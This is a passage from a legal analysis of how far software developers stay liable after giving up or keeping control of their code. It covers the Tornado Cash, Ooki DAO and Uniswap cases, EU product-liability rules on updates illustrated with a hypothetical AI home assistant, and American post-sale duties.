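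The name of the offence is misleading, because prosecutors relied on a part of the statute that applies whether or not the business needed a licence. That part covers moving money that the defendant knows comes from crime or is meant to support it. This is close to what the Dutch judges condemned. It also fits the facts both sides had agreed on, since Storm knew about the criminal deposits.

Mayer Brown inferred that Storm's argument about lack of control had not persuaded the jurors. That is possible, but a verdict form does not include reasons. Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled in 2024, when she refused to dismiss the charges, that a person can transmit money under this statute without controlling it. Jurors could therefore have believed everything Storm said about the pools and still convicted him. At least some jurors were not convinced on the two charges where an agreement with launderers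 or sanctioned hackers mattered most.

The conviction may not stand. Failla said after the verdict that its stability was "very much in play". In September 2025, Storm asked her to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient, and she heard argument in April 2026. She had not ruled by late August, when she set a retrial on the two unresolved charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Those charges carry up to 40 years in prison, compared with up to five for the existing conviction.

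Storm's lawyers have also cited a recent Supreme Court decision that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for providing a service that some customers misused to copy music illegally. It is a civil copyright case, so it does not settle what counts as a criminal conspiracy. It also fits poorly with the argument from lost control, because an internet provider can disconnect a customer whenever it likes. If the decision helps Storm, it is because providing a general service is different from joining in its misuse, which would be just as true if he could have switched the pools off.

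### Handing control to token holders

A developer can give control to other people instead of destroying it. bZeroX, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, ran a trading platform on Ethereum from 2019 to 2021. Customers could bet on the prices of digital assets with borrowed money, a service that American law lets businesses offer to the public only under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 2021 the founders transferred the platform to a DAO run by its token holders. The DAO later renamed itself Ooki DAO.

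The agency alleged that the founders told their community the transfer would put the platform beyond enforcement. It quoted one founder as explaining that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be nothing they could do, because they would have given everything to the community. On this account, the founders planned in advance to argue that they had lost control.

The transfer to the DAO protected neither the founders nor the DAO from enforcement action. In September 2022 the CFTC (2022) announced a settlement in which bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, paid $250,000 for offering illegal trading and acting as an unregistered broker. The order treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group of people pursuing a common purpose without forming a company, and held Bean and Kistner responsible, as active members, for what the DAO did after the transfer. The CFTC sued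 the DAO itself on the same day.

In June 2023 William Orrick, a federal judge in California, ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the law and had broken it. He imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent trading bans, and ordered the DAO and any company hosting its website to take the site down (CFTC, 2023). The CFTC's head of enforcement called the decision a "wake-up call" for people who hope to get round the law by adopting a DAO (quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person*, 2023).

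The ruling is a weaker precedent than that remark suggests. Hunton's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* explains that nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Orrick therefore gave judgment by default, and no defendant tested the agency's theory at trial. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger had dissented when the agency brought the case, arguing among other things that the statute gave it no authority to do so.

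The theory also gives token holders a reason not to use their shared control to make the software safer. According to Willkie, the CFTC counted token holders as members of the association if they had voted on how to run the platform. A holder who voted to add identity checks would therefore be a member and possibly liable for the association's violations, while one who never voted would not.

Tornado Cash had a DAO too, and Pertsev's judges gave two reasons why it made no difference to his case. First, token holders could not alter the pools, so the founders had given them no power over the part that did the laundering. Second, the founders had kept much of the power they claimed to give up. They and a few investors received 30% of the ten million tokens, few other people voted, and the team remained the main source of ideas and code. The team also made at least one change without asking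 the token holders.

The first reason would apply even to an honest handover. The Ooki founders handed control to others, whom the CFTC could then charge, but nobody received control when the Tornado Cash founders locked their pools. A court that wants to hold someone responsible for what a locked program does can therefore choose only between its users and its makers.

### The Uniswap investors and the missing defendants

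Uniswap is an exchange that runs on smart contracts. Nessa Risley and five other people bought tokens there that turned out to be worthless. They sued Uniswap Labs, the company that developed the exchange, along with its chief executive and several investors, because they could not find the people who had cheated them.

On an ordinary exchange, a buyer's order has to match a seller's. Uniswap uses pools that hold two kinds of token, and a formula sets the price. If the pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of the other, each trade must leave *x* × *y* equal to a constant, *k*. A common fraud, the "rug pull", works like this (leaving out the 0.3% trading fee):

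1. A fraudster invents a token and opens a pool with 10 Ether and 1,000,000 of the new tokens, so *k* is 10,000,000. In return the pool issues the fraudster a receipt for its contents.
2. A buyer pays in 10 Ether. The pool now holds 20 Ether, so it must keep 500,000 tokens, and the buyer receives the other 500,000.
3. The fraudster hands back the receipt and takes out all 20 Ether and the remaining tokens. The buyer still has 500,000 tokens, but the pool has nothing left to exchange for them.

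The software does its job correctly at every step. Honest traders use the same functions to open pools, buy tokens and withdraw their money.

The company's control was limited in much the same way as at Tornado Cash. It ran the main website and had removed some tokens from it in 2021, but it could not remove them from the exchange contracts, which anyone could still reach by another route. The plaintiffs argued that the defendants still controlled the exchange, citing the large share of voting tokens they believed the defendants held and a built-in switch that could divert part of the trading fees, though nobody had ever turned it on.

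Storm's judge, Failla, also heard this case, *Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc*, and dismissed it before trial (Failla, 2023). She said that the plaintiffs had "an identifiable injury but no identifiable defendant" and that existing law gave them no remedy on the claims they had brought. She also said that the website and the exchange contracts were distinct, "likely by design", and that she was concerned about holding people liable under the securities laws for designing a platform that those laws do not cover.

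Failla treated a design that avoids liability as something people may choose, and the Dutch judges treated it as a reason for blame, but they were discussing different kinds of law. Securities statutes regulate certain activities, such as selling shares to the public, and a business may lawfully arrange its affairs to avoid those activities. The ban on laundering applies to everyone. Pertsev had taken legal advice that American financial regulations did not require him to build in identity checks, and his judges replied that being exempt from those rules did not permit him to launder money.

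In *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the federal claims. They found that the defendants had not sold the scam tokens, because they never owned them, and that their social media posts praising the platform were too remote from the purchases to count as soliciting them. The plaintiffs could not cancel their contracts through this suit either, because any unlawful contract was with the token's issuer or whoever had supplied the pool, not with the company. The judges agreed with Failla that it "defies logic" to hold the person who wrote a smart contract liable under the securities statute for a stranger's misuse of the platform. Their order does not bind later courts.

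They sent the state-law claims back to Failla's court, which dismissed those too on 2 March 2026. To show that Uniswap had aided the frauds, the plaintiffs needed to prove that it knew about them and gave substantial help. According to National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026), they failed on both points. Uniswap had to know about the particular frauds, not just that fraud happens on its exchange, and the plaintiffs had complained to the company only after they lost their money. The court also held that running a marketplace is not substantial help, just as a bank does not assist a money launderer merely by holding his account and WhatsApp does not assist a drug dealer who uses it to arrange a sale.

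Uniswap's developers won, but apparently not because they had made their contracts unmodifiable. In rejecting the federal claims, the judges compared the exchange to Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange. The operators of those exchanges can change their systems and suspend trading in a suspicious share, just as a bank can suspend an account and WhatsApp can suspend a user. If providing a service does not by itself make these companies liable for strangers' frauds, the developers of an unmodifiable exchange do not need its unmodifiability to avoid liability.

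Locking the software might still help the defendants in a limited way. Under the state claims, doing nothing could count as substantial help if a defendant consciously and recklessly ignored a duty to act, but it is hard to argue that someone should have stopped a trade that nobody could stop. This argument would not cover the website, because Uniswap had shown that it could remove a token there.

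The difference between Uniswap's developers, who won, and Pertsev, who lost, has more to do with knowledge than with control. The American court required proof that the company knew about the particular frauds in time to further or conceal them. In Pertsev's case, it was enough that he knew there was a significant chance that the money came from crime, and the judges also had messages about specific thefts. What the software did mattered too. An exchange swaps tokens, which is harmless in itself, and the fraud lay in what the issuers told buyers and then did with the pool. A mixer hides where money came from, so when a thief uses it, the software carries out part of the crime.

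### Strangers' crimes and faults in the software

None of these cases involved software that malfunctioned. The pools paid out the correct amounts, and Uniswap's formula gave the correct prices.

Suppose instead that a programmer had made a mistake in the formula, so that a large trade emptied the pool and a depositor lost their money. Most of the reasoning that protected Uniswap would no longer apply. Because no fraud was involved, the developers could not blame a third party or argue that they had not known about a particular fraud. A negligence claim would depend on whether a careful programmer would have found the mistake before release, and a strict product liability claim, where the law allows one, would depend on whether the software was defective.

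Giving up control also affects misuse and faults differently. Locking a program does not make strangers dishonest, but it leaves the developer unable to stop what they do with it. A fault is usually present at release, when the developer still has complete control, and locking the program makes the fault permanent. A developer who knows that no correction will be possible therefore has reason to test more thoroughly than one who can release a fix the next day.

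In a trial in Manhattan in 2026, prosecutors accused a security consultant of stealing about $53 million by exploiting bugs in Uranium Finance, another decentralised exchange. The defence replied that prosecutors could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. Whoever took the money was a third party misusing the software, as in the Uniswap case, but could do it only because the software was faulty. A conviction would not show that the exchange's programmers had been careful, and a customer who lost money might reasonably blame both them and the thief.

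The line also depends on what counts as a fault. Pertsev's judges criticised Tornado Cash for its "severe lack" of functions for identifying users and detecting crime. That was a criminal case, but an injured person's lawyer could make the same complaint in a product liability claim, arguing that the software worked as its makers intended but was unsafe by design. A court that accepted this argument would be treating foreseeable misuse as a design flaw. The victims of a hack could then base their case on the choices the developers made before release, without having to prove that the developers knew about the particular theft.

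## The EU Product Liability Directive: liability that lasts as long as the power to update

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly extends strict product liability to software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a customer's device or on the maker's servers. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A maker may be liable for faults that arise after the sale if it can still update the product, but often has a defence if it cannot.

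Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Damage to the defective product itself doesn't count, nor does damage to property used only for work. Purely financial loss isn't enough by itself. A depositor who lost money to a mistake in an exchange's pricing formula would therefore probably need another kind of claim, since the missing tokens would have passed to someone else rather than been destroyed.

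The Directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially. It does not treat information as a product either, so Wagner (2026) concluded in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, a written opinion for the German parliament, that someone who fell ill after following a chatbot's wrong medical advice could not claim under these rules.

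### How the power to update extends liability

The Directive defines "manufacturer's control" broadly. Under Article 4(5)(b), a maker has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", either itself or through someone else, even if it has never supplied one. Recital 19 adds that a product stays within the maker's control after release for as long as the maker keeps this ability. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but are not rules themselves.) A business that supplied an upgradeable smart contract and kept the upgrade key would have control of it in this sense.

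Control alone does not make anyone liable. The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. But if an AI system's complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the Directive requires the claimant to show only that a defect is likely, and the maker must then disprove it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Expectations rise over time, so the outcome can depend on which date the court uses. Under Article 7(2)(e), a court takes into account when the product reached the market or, if the maker kept control after that, when it left the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates on the day of an accident still has control. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's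 bill to carry out the Directive, states in its official commentary that the court should use the date of the damage in such a case.

If the product is defective, the maker can still escape liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11(1). Two of them depend on time:

- Under point (c), the maker shows that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This is the later-defect defence.
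- Under point (e), the maker shows that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This is the undiscoverable-defect defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a maker's own ignorance is no excuse.

Article 11(2) then removes the later-defect defence if the defect is due to software, an update, a connected digital service, a substantial modification of the product, or "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety", provided that the cause is within the manufacturer's control. The paragraph begins "By way of derogation from paragraph 1, point (c)", so it does not affect the undiscoverable-defect defence.

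However, keeping control also makes that defence harder to use. Point (e) concerns knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which weighs against reading "or" as letting a maker choose the earlier date, when people knew less. The German government also rejects that reading. Under its bill, a maker that keeps control has to follow the progress of science and fix faults as they become discoverable.

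Recital 51 says the Directive does not itself oblige a maker to send updates. The German commentary calls updating an *Obliegenheit*, something a person must do to protect their own legal position but cannot be forced to do. An authority could not use the Directive to order a maker to fix a fault, but a maker that leaves it unfixed may have to pay when someone gets hurt.

Liability can also end while the maker still has the power to update. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, and ordinary updates don't restart that period. A maker that still supports a device in its twelfth year is therefore usually safe from new claims about that device under the Directive.

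### Two makers of the same device

Suppose two companies start selling the same AI home assistant, which can switch heaters on and off, in January 2027. Maker A can send updates to its version, but Maker B built its version without an update channel. In autumn 2029, the assistant leaves a heater running and starts a fire. The owner has €20,000 in medical costs and lost earnings, and the fire destroys €30,000 worth of household belongings. It also destroys the €200 assistant, which the owner cannot claim for under the Directive. The owner therefore claims €50,000, plus compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it.

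Each maker's liability depends on why the fault appeared in the third year. The table is based on three assumptions: Maker A had not sent a correction, the device could lawfully be sold without an update channel, and a court would follow the German bill on timing.

| Cause of the fire | Maker A (updates) | Maker B (no updates) |
|---|---|---|
| A counting error in the original code keeps the heater on after 1,000 days | €50,000 | €50,000 |
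| Criminals can now break encryption that was adequate in 2027 | €50,000 | Nothing |
| The original code has a flaw that nobody could have found until early 2029 | €50,000 | Nothing |
| The original code has a flaw that nobody could have found before the fire | Nothing | Nothing |
| The maker's own update contains an error | €50,000 | Cannot happen |

The counting error was in both devices when they were sold, and competent testing would have found it, so neither defence works. Both makers are liable, even though the error did no harm for almost three years. Maker A is in the better position because it could have corrected the error with an update before any device reached its thousandth day, while Maker B would have had to recall every device. An update channel can therefore prevent a maker's liability as well as prolong it.

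The two makers differ most clearly in the encryption case. A court would judge Maker A's device by the security people could expect in 2029, and find that it needed an update. Article 11(2) would then prevent Maker A from arguing that the device was safe when it was sold. Under Article 13(1), a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability for a defective product, so the criminal's break-in would not help Maker A. The court would judge Maker B's device by the expectations of 2027, and might not find it defective. If it did, Maker B could use the later-defect defence, and would need to show only that the defect probably arose after the sale.

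The later-defect defence would not help either maker with the hidden flaw, because the flaw was always in the code. Maker A also loses the undiscoverable-defect defence, since the flaw became discoverable while it still had control. Maker B can rely on the state of knowledge in 2027, but this is much harder than it looks in the table, because it would have to prove that no expert anywhere could have found the flaw then. Wagner reports no known case in 40 years of a manufacturer succeeding with this defence in Germany. German courts refuse it for manufacturing faults, such as a badly assembled unit, and allow it only for faults in design or instructions.

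This matters because code does not wear out, so a bug found in a three-year-old program that nobody has changed has usually been there for three years. Maker B's advantage is therefore mostly limited to liability arising from changes in the world around the program, such as better attacks, stricter safety standards and new products that interact with it badly. It has much less protection from liability for its own old mistakes.

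If nobody could have found the flaw before the fire, neither maker is liable. A court that read Article 11(2) as removing both defences would wrongly hold Maker A liable in this case.

Maker A would also be better off if it had sent a correction that the owner ignored. Recital 51 excludes liability for a missing security update when installing it was beyond the maker's control, such as when the owner does not install it. For other defects, Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the owner was at fault.

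### Products that are defective because nobody can update them

The table was based on the assumption that selling the device without an update channel is lawful, which will often be false. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires, and under Article 7(2)(f), courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many connected products to deal with security weaknesses after the sale.

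If Maker B broke such a rule by leaving out the update channel, the defect existed on the day of sale, so the later-defect defence would fail. The undiscoverable-defect defence would also fail, because anyone could have seen in 2027 that the device had no way to receive updates. Maker B would then owe the same €50,000 as Maker A in the encryption case, as long as the owner could show that an update would have prevented the fire. If Maker A had sent its customers an update that stopped the attack, Maker B would find it hard to argue that updates were pointless.

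The Directive is inconsistent about how strong the owner's case would be. Wagner points out that breaking a safety rule seems to make a product defective outright under Article 7(1), but under Article 10(2)(b) it only creates a presumption that the product is defective, which the maker can try to disprove. He expects that the EU's Court of Justice will have to resolve the conflict. If only the presumption applied, Maker B could argue that its device was safe enough without updates, perhaps because it rarely connected to the internet.

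Even if no specific law required an update channel, the public might reasonably expect one. Under recital 30, the level of safety people can expect depends partly on a product's expected lifespan, which might be one Christmas for a toy and fifteen years for a heating controller. Maker B couldn't solve the problem by printing "this device cannot be updated" on the box, because under recital 31 a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. It could make the device safer in other ways, such as adding a separate mechanical switch that cuts the power when a heater gets too hot, whatever the software does.

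Maker B faces a further difficulty if its AI system keeps learning in the customer's home. Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn after release affects the product, and recital 32 says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Suppose Maker B's assistant gradually learned from a family's habits to keep the heater on all night. Maker B could argue that this behaviour began in 2029, long after it lost control of the assistant. The owner could reply that the defect was in the design, which from the start allowed the assistant to learn something so dangerous.

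The recital is about products that can learn or acquire new features. Many AI models stop learning before release but still surprise their makers when given an untested input. Their makers could not blame this behaviour on later learning, since the parameters that produced it were fixed at release. Such a case is more like the hidden flaw in the table. A maker would have to show that nobody could have discovered the behaviour, which is difficult if more testing would have revealed it.

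### Why releasing an update does not admit a defect

Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one exists or comes later, and the article expressly includes updates and upgrades among better products. Makers might otherwise worry that every correction they send will become evidence that the earlier version was defective. If Maker A releases a version in 2028 that detects overheating more quickly, an owner who had a fire in 2027 cannot win simply by pointing to the new version.

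The rule also protects Maker B. The owner of its device cannot prove a defect merely by showing that Maker A sells a device that receives updates. But because the rule says "sole reason", the owner can still use the better product as one piece of evidence among several. If an update's release notes revealed that the old version let strangers control the heater, for example, the owner would rely on that danger rather than on the existence of the update. Article 7(3) therefore removes one reason to avoid issuing corrections, but a maker still has some reason to be careful about what it writes in the release notes.

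### Giving up control after the sale

Maker B never had an update channel. A maker could also start with one and later remove it, as the Tornado Cash developers did by destroying their keys. Suppose that at the end of 2028 Maker A destroys the only keys that let its devices verify updates. From then on, it can't update them.

Destroying the keys seems to end Maker A's control under Article 4(5)(b). A court would then judge the device by the expectations of late 2028. Maker A would still have to pay for any defect that existed and was discoverable by then, but for dangers that arose in 2029, it would be in much the same position as Maker B. Deciding to stop sending updates would not have ended its control, because control depends on the *ability* to send them. Handing the job to another company would not have ended it either, because a maker keeps control if it can supply updates through a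 third party.

The Directive has no express rule against giving up control to avoid liability. Article 15 prevents a maker from excluding its liability by contract, but this does not cover destroying keys. For Article 11(2) to apply, a missing update must also have been "within the manufacturer's control", and it is unclear at what time. If the relevant time is the day of the fire, Maker A regains the later-defect defence by destroying its keys. If it is the time when a maker should have prepared for foreseeable threats, destroying them gives Maker A less protection.

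A court could also find that cutting off the devices made them defective immediately, before anyone attacked them. If people reasonably expect a home assistant to stay secure for ten years, one that can't receive security fixes after its second year may already fall short. The argument would be strongest if Maker A had advertised years of support, and weaker if it had lost the keys in a fire. But strict liability does not require carelessness, so even an accidental loss might not excuse the maker.

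The owner may also have a claim under national law, because the Directive leaves in place claims that rest on the maker's fault rather than on a defect alone. In another opinion for the German parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wendehorst (2026) notes that German courts can develop fault-based liability for producers outside the product liability statute and ease the burden of proof so much that the result resembles strict liability. "Nothing" in the table therefore means nothing under the Directive, and a maker that knew about a danger and didn't warn its customers might still have to pay under national law.

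### Disagreement about what control means

Wendehorst calls the definition of manufacturer's control one of the Directive's weak points. She doesn't explain why, but one difficulty is that the ability to send updates is only one kind of control. Under Article 4(5)(a), a maker also has control if it "performs" the integration or supply of a component, including software. Maker B installed the assistant's software itself. Read literally, the definition puts that software within Maker B's control even though Maker B can never change it. Maker B would then lose the later-defect defence under Article 11(2) whenever the software caused the defect.

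Recital 50 gives the literal reading some support, because it treats software as within the maker's control if the maker supplied it, and mentions machine-learning algorithms. But the recital's justification for the rule is that digital technology lets makers exercise control after the sale, which Maker B cannot do. The literal reading would also leave little purpose for a separate rule about the ability to update, since almost every maker supplies the software in its own products. The narrower reading is more convincing, but until the Court of Justice rules, a maker that leaves out updates in the hope of keeping this defence takes a risk.

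Wendehorst's main criticism is of section 8 of the German bill, which judges a product as of the date it left the maker's control. In the Directive, that date is only one of many circumstances that a court weighs. She says that she likes the German solution, which was part of a draft she developed in 2021 and 2022, but that the European Commission later put timing in the list of circumstances instead. The two approaches differ slightly in substance, especially over who has to prove what, and she doubts that the German version complies with the Directive. She also thinks that it relies more heavily on the definition of control than the definition may justify.

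The German approach would sharpen the difference between the two makers. With a fixed date, a court would have to apply the expectations of 2027 to Maker B and those of 2029 to Maker A. If timing is only one circumstance, the court could also weigh the expected lifespan of both devices and Maker B's choice to leave out updates, and the results might be closer together. Wagner views the bill as a whole more favourably. He thinks it rearranges the Directive's complicated provisions well and makes them easier for German judges to use.

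### How member states are putting the rules into force

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and they generally may not make it stricter or more lenient. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026 and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria was running late. Its justice ministry took comments on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Such delays matter because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law.

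Article 18 lets states restrict the undiscoverable-defect defence. A state that already holds makers liable for undiscoverable defects may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants to introduce such a rule may do so only for particular kinds of product and for reasons of public interest. The German government proposed to keep the defence, except for products containing genetically modified organisms, where German law already excludes it. Wagner supported this, arguing that the defence is so narrow that it has left no significant gaps in liability.

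A state that removed the defence for AI home devices would change two rows of the table. Both makers would pay €50,000 for a flaw the device had when sold, however hard it was to find and whether or not they could have corrected it later. Maker B would keep an advantage only if the device was safe when sold and became dangerous afterwards.

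## American product law: faults discovered after sale and the duty to fix them

Whether a maker can still update its product matters less under American product law than under the EU Directive. Most products are judged as they were on the day of sale, and their makers have only limited duties afterwards. Giving up control of a product therefore reduces a maker's liability less in the United States than in the EU.

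Most of this law comes from state courts, so it varies by state. Lawyers usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. It is guidance for judges, although the newsletter Hyperdimensional notes that people often treat it like a statute.

### Judging the design on the day of sale

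Under section 2 of the Restatement, a product can be defective because of a manufacturing error, an unsafe design, or inadequate warnings. A bug usually counts as a design defect, since every copy of the software contains it. To prove a design defect, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This test is close to negligence, though lawyers often call it strict liability. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes that negligence principles govern design and warning cases, and that nobody can seriously dispute this any longer.

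This test fits software awkwardly because a complex program will predictably contain bugs, but finding a particular one before release may be impractical. Smith explains in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013 draft, published in the *Georgetown Law Journal* in 2014) that courts generally assume the maker of a mechanical product knew about its dangers. Under New York's standard jury instruction, for example, jurors need not find that the maker knew or should have known of the danger. If a court took this approach to software, the jury would compare the risk with the cost of writing safer code and ignore the cost of finding the bug. The maker could then be liable for an old bug that was very hard to find, whether or not it could still correct it.

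### Warnings and recalls after the sale

Suppose a company sells a smoke alarm in 2027 that connects to the owner's home network. In 2029 a new kind of router reaches the shops, and its messages make the alarm freeze, so that it no longer detects smoke. Section 10 of the Restatement makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. Four conditions have to hold:

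1. The seller is aware of a serious danger in the product, or would be if it paid reasonable attention.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

If owners have complained about frozen alarms and the company has its customers' email addresses, all four probably hold. It doesn't matter that the alarm worked with every router on sale in 2027. Medmarc's *Post-Sale Duties* explains that a seller can be liable for negligence after the sale even if the product wasn't defective when sold, and that a good warning later doesn't excuse selling a defective product.

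The lack of an update channel is not a defence to this claim, because the maker can email owners a warning without having access to the alarm. Owners can respond by buying another alarm. The duty would be harder to apply to software whose maker doesn't know who uses it, such as a program that strangers reach through a blockchain, although the maker could still post a public warning.

Businesses dislike section 10 because the duty it describes has no obvious end. Ross (2003), in *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*, reports that the two professors who drafted the Restatement called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". More than thirty states had adopted some post-sale duty by the time Smith wrote, but their versions differed.

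Section 11 requires much less of sellers. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a statute or regulation requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out negligently. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, calls the idea of a general duty to recall one of the most thoroughly debunked in the field. On this view, the alarm company must tell its customers about the router problem, but it doesn't have to repair or replace their alarms unless a regulator orders it to or the original design was defective.

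### Smith's argument that connection creates duties

The Restatement's drafters assumed that a seller loses touch with a product when a customer takes it home. Their commentary describes tracing and warning buyers as daunting and "invariably costly". Smith argues that this view is out of date for connected products. He defines "proximity" as a seller's information about, access to and control over its products, their users and their uses. He expects the seller's duties to grow as proximity grows.

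Each kind of proximity weakens a different limit on liability. A company that receives error reports from its alarms will learn about dangers it could once have missed without being at fault. Customer accounts make the owners easy to find, and a message on the device costs almost nothing. If the company can also change the software remotely, it is harder to justify requiring only a warning.

One of Smith's two routes to a duty to update is to treat each update as a new transaction. His example is a home security system whose software updates automatically a year after purchase. A court might judge the changes in that update by what the seller knew and could do at the time of the update, and perhaps also judge related changes that the seller could have made but didn't. An ordinary design-defect claim would then cover faults that only became apparent after the original sale. Peck (2022), in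 *Products Liability Revolution*, similarly writes that a connected product "never actually leaves its maker's remote but ever-present hands".

The other route is to base the duty on the continuing relationship, whether or not anything resembles a new sale. Both routes depend on the maker staying connected to the product, so neither works well against a company that sold its alarm with no connection back to the company.

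Smith also considers claims for enabling someone else's wrongdoing. People who lend a car or gun to someone they know is unfit to have it can be liable for the harm that follows. Courts are less likely to apply this rule to outright sales and gifts, because the owner has given up control. This helps a maker that gives up control of its product. But in a Tennessee case where petrol station employees helped a visibly drunk driver buy fuel, the court said the supplier needs to have control only at the moment of handing the thing over. Under this reasoning, a maker that knowingly supplied dangerous software to an unfit user could not defend itself by saying it had no control afterwards.

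### Does the ability to update create a duty to do so?

Judges have mostly refused to make manufacturers improve products they have already sold. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich* (1993), the Kansas Supreme Court considered a duty to warn after sale but rejected a duty to update. In *Modelski v. Navistar* (1999), an Illinois appeals court objected that such a duty would make manufacturers guarantee that old products always met current safety standards.

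The Michigan Supreme Court left more room for a duty to fix in *Gregory v. Cincinnati* (1995), declining to impose one "absent some assumption of a duty or some controlling relationship". A maker that can rewrite a device's software at any time is arguably in a controlling relationship with it, though the court was not discussing software.

Three aviation decisions between 1964 and 1979 recognised a duty to update. Smith thinks this was partly because aircraft makers kept advising their customers on maintenance, operation and overhaul. Douglas Richmond, a legal scholar who opposes the duty, concluded from the cases that it arises only when the danger is so serious that a warning would not protect people, and the maker can identify and locate the owners and regain control of the product.

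Remote updates make it easier for a maker to find owners and regain control of its products. A duty to update would still require a serious danger, which may be hard to show when a warning to stop using the product might be enough, as with a smoke alarm that can't be modified. A warning would be less adequate for a heart implant, which the patient can't simply stop using. Control therefore makes a duty to update more plausible but doesn't establish one, and the best argument for that duty doesn't apply to a maker that has truly lost control.

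Carmakers' control over the cars they have sold can be incomplete, because they may rely on owners to install remote updates. According to Motor1, General Motors' warranty booklets for 2025 and 2026 cars make owners responsible for installing these updates within 45 days, and exclude damage that results from failing to do so. This term limits what GM has promised the buyer, but it would not obviously defeat a claim by a pedestrian whom the car injured.

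Lawsuits have also concerned remote updates that allegedly did damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, the owner of a 2011 car alleged that a signal sent during a satellite-radio promotion made the car's entertainment system restart continuously and drained the battery. A federal judge in Georgia dismissed the negligence claim in September 2021 but let other claims continue, and Seyfarth, a law firm, later reported a proposed settlement. The case shows that a company can face legal claims for using its access carelessly, which fits section 11's rule on voluntary recalls, but it does not establish whether Porsche would have had to send an update that the car needed. Smith suggests that some updates are "virtual recalls", which a seller must carry out with reasonable care once it begins them.

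### When a jury can hear about a patch

In federal trials, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) bars an injured person from using measures a company took after the injury to prove negligence, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule applies to measures that would have made the injury less likely. Many states have similar rules.

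The official notes give two reasons. First, a repair is not really an admission of fault, because a careful company may also learn from an accident. The notes quote an English judge who rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The second and more important reason is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer.

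According to the 1997 notes, the protection covers only measures taken after the event that caused the harm. An earlier measure isn't excluded, even if the company took it long after designing the product. Suppose one family suffers a fire in January 2030 when its alarm freezes. The company releases a patch in March, and in May another family suffers a fire because its alarm never installed the patch. The rule keeps out the patch as proof of a defect at the January family's trial, but not at the May family's, because the company released it before the May fire. A comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the state legislature, cites a case allowing evidence of design changes made after the customer bought the product but before the accident.

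A patch can therefore be evidence in exactly the cases where customers didn't receive it in time, but this deters patching less than it might seem to. A prompt patch also helps the company show that it acted responsibly towards the May family, and a judge can exclude evidence whose unfair effect on the jury would substantially outweigh its value as evidence. Leaving the fault unpatched would probably injure more people and give the company nothing helpful to tell the jury.

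Even the January family can use the patch as evidence for some other purposes. If the company claims that no correction was feasible, the family can use the patch to show that one was. The family can also use it if the company tells the jury that it had no control over the alarm. The notes cite a case in which a road contractor's later warning signs were evidence that it controlled that stretch of road. These exceptions apply only to points that the company disputes, so the company can often keep the patch out by conceding them.

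### Leaving out updates as a design defect

A maker that gives up control of its product must still warn its customers, but courts have little basis for making it send corrections. However, choosing to sell a product that nobody can correct is a design decision, and section 2 lets a jury judge design decisions. If a patchable version was feasible at the time of sale, the injured person can offer it as the reasonable alternative design. Smith briefly raises this possibility, writing that a lack of remote updatability "may itself constitute a design defect".

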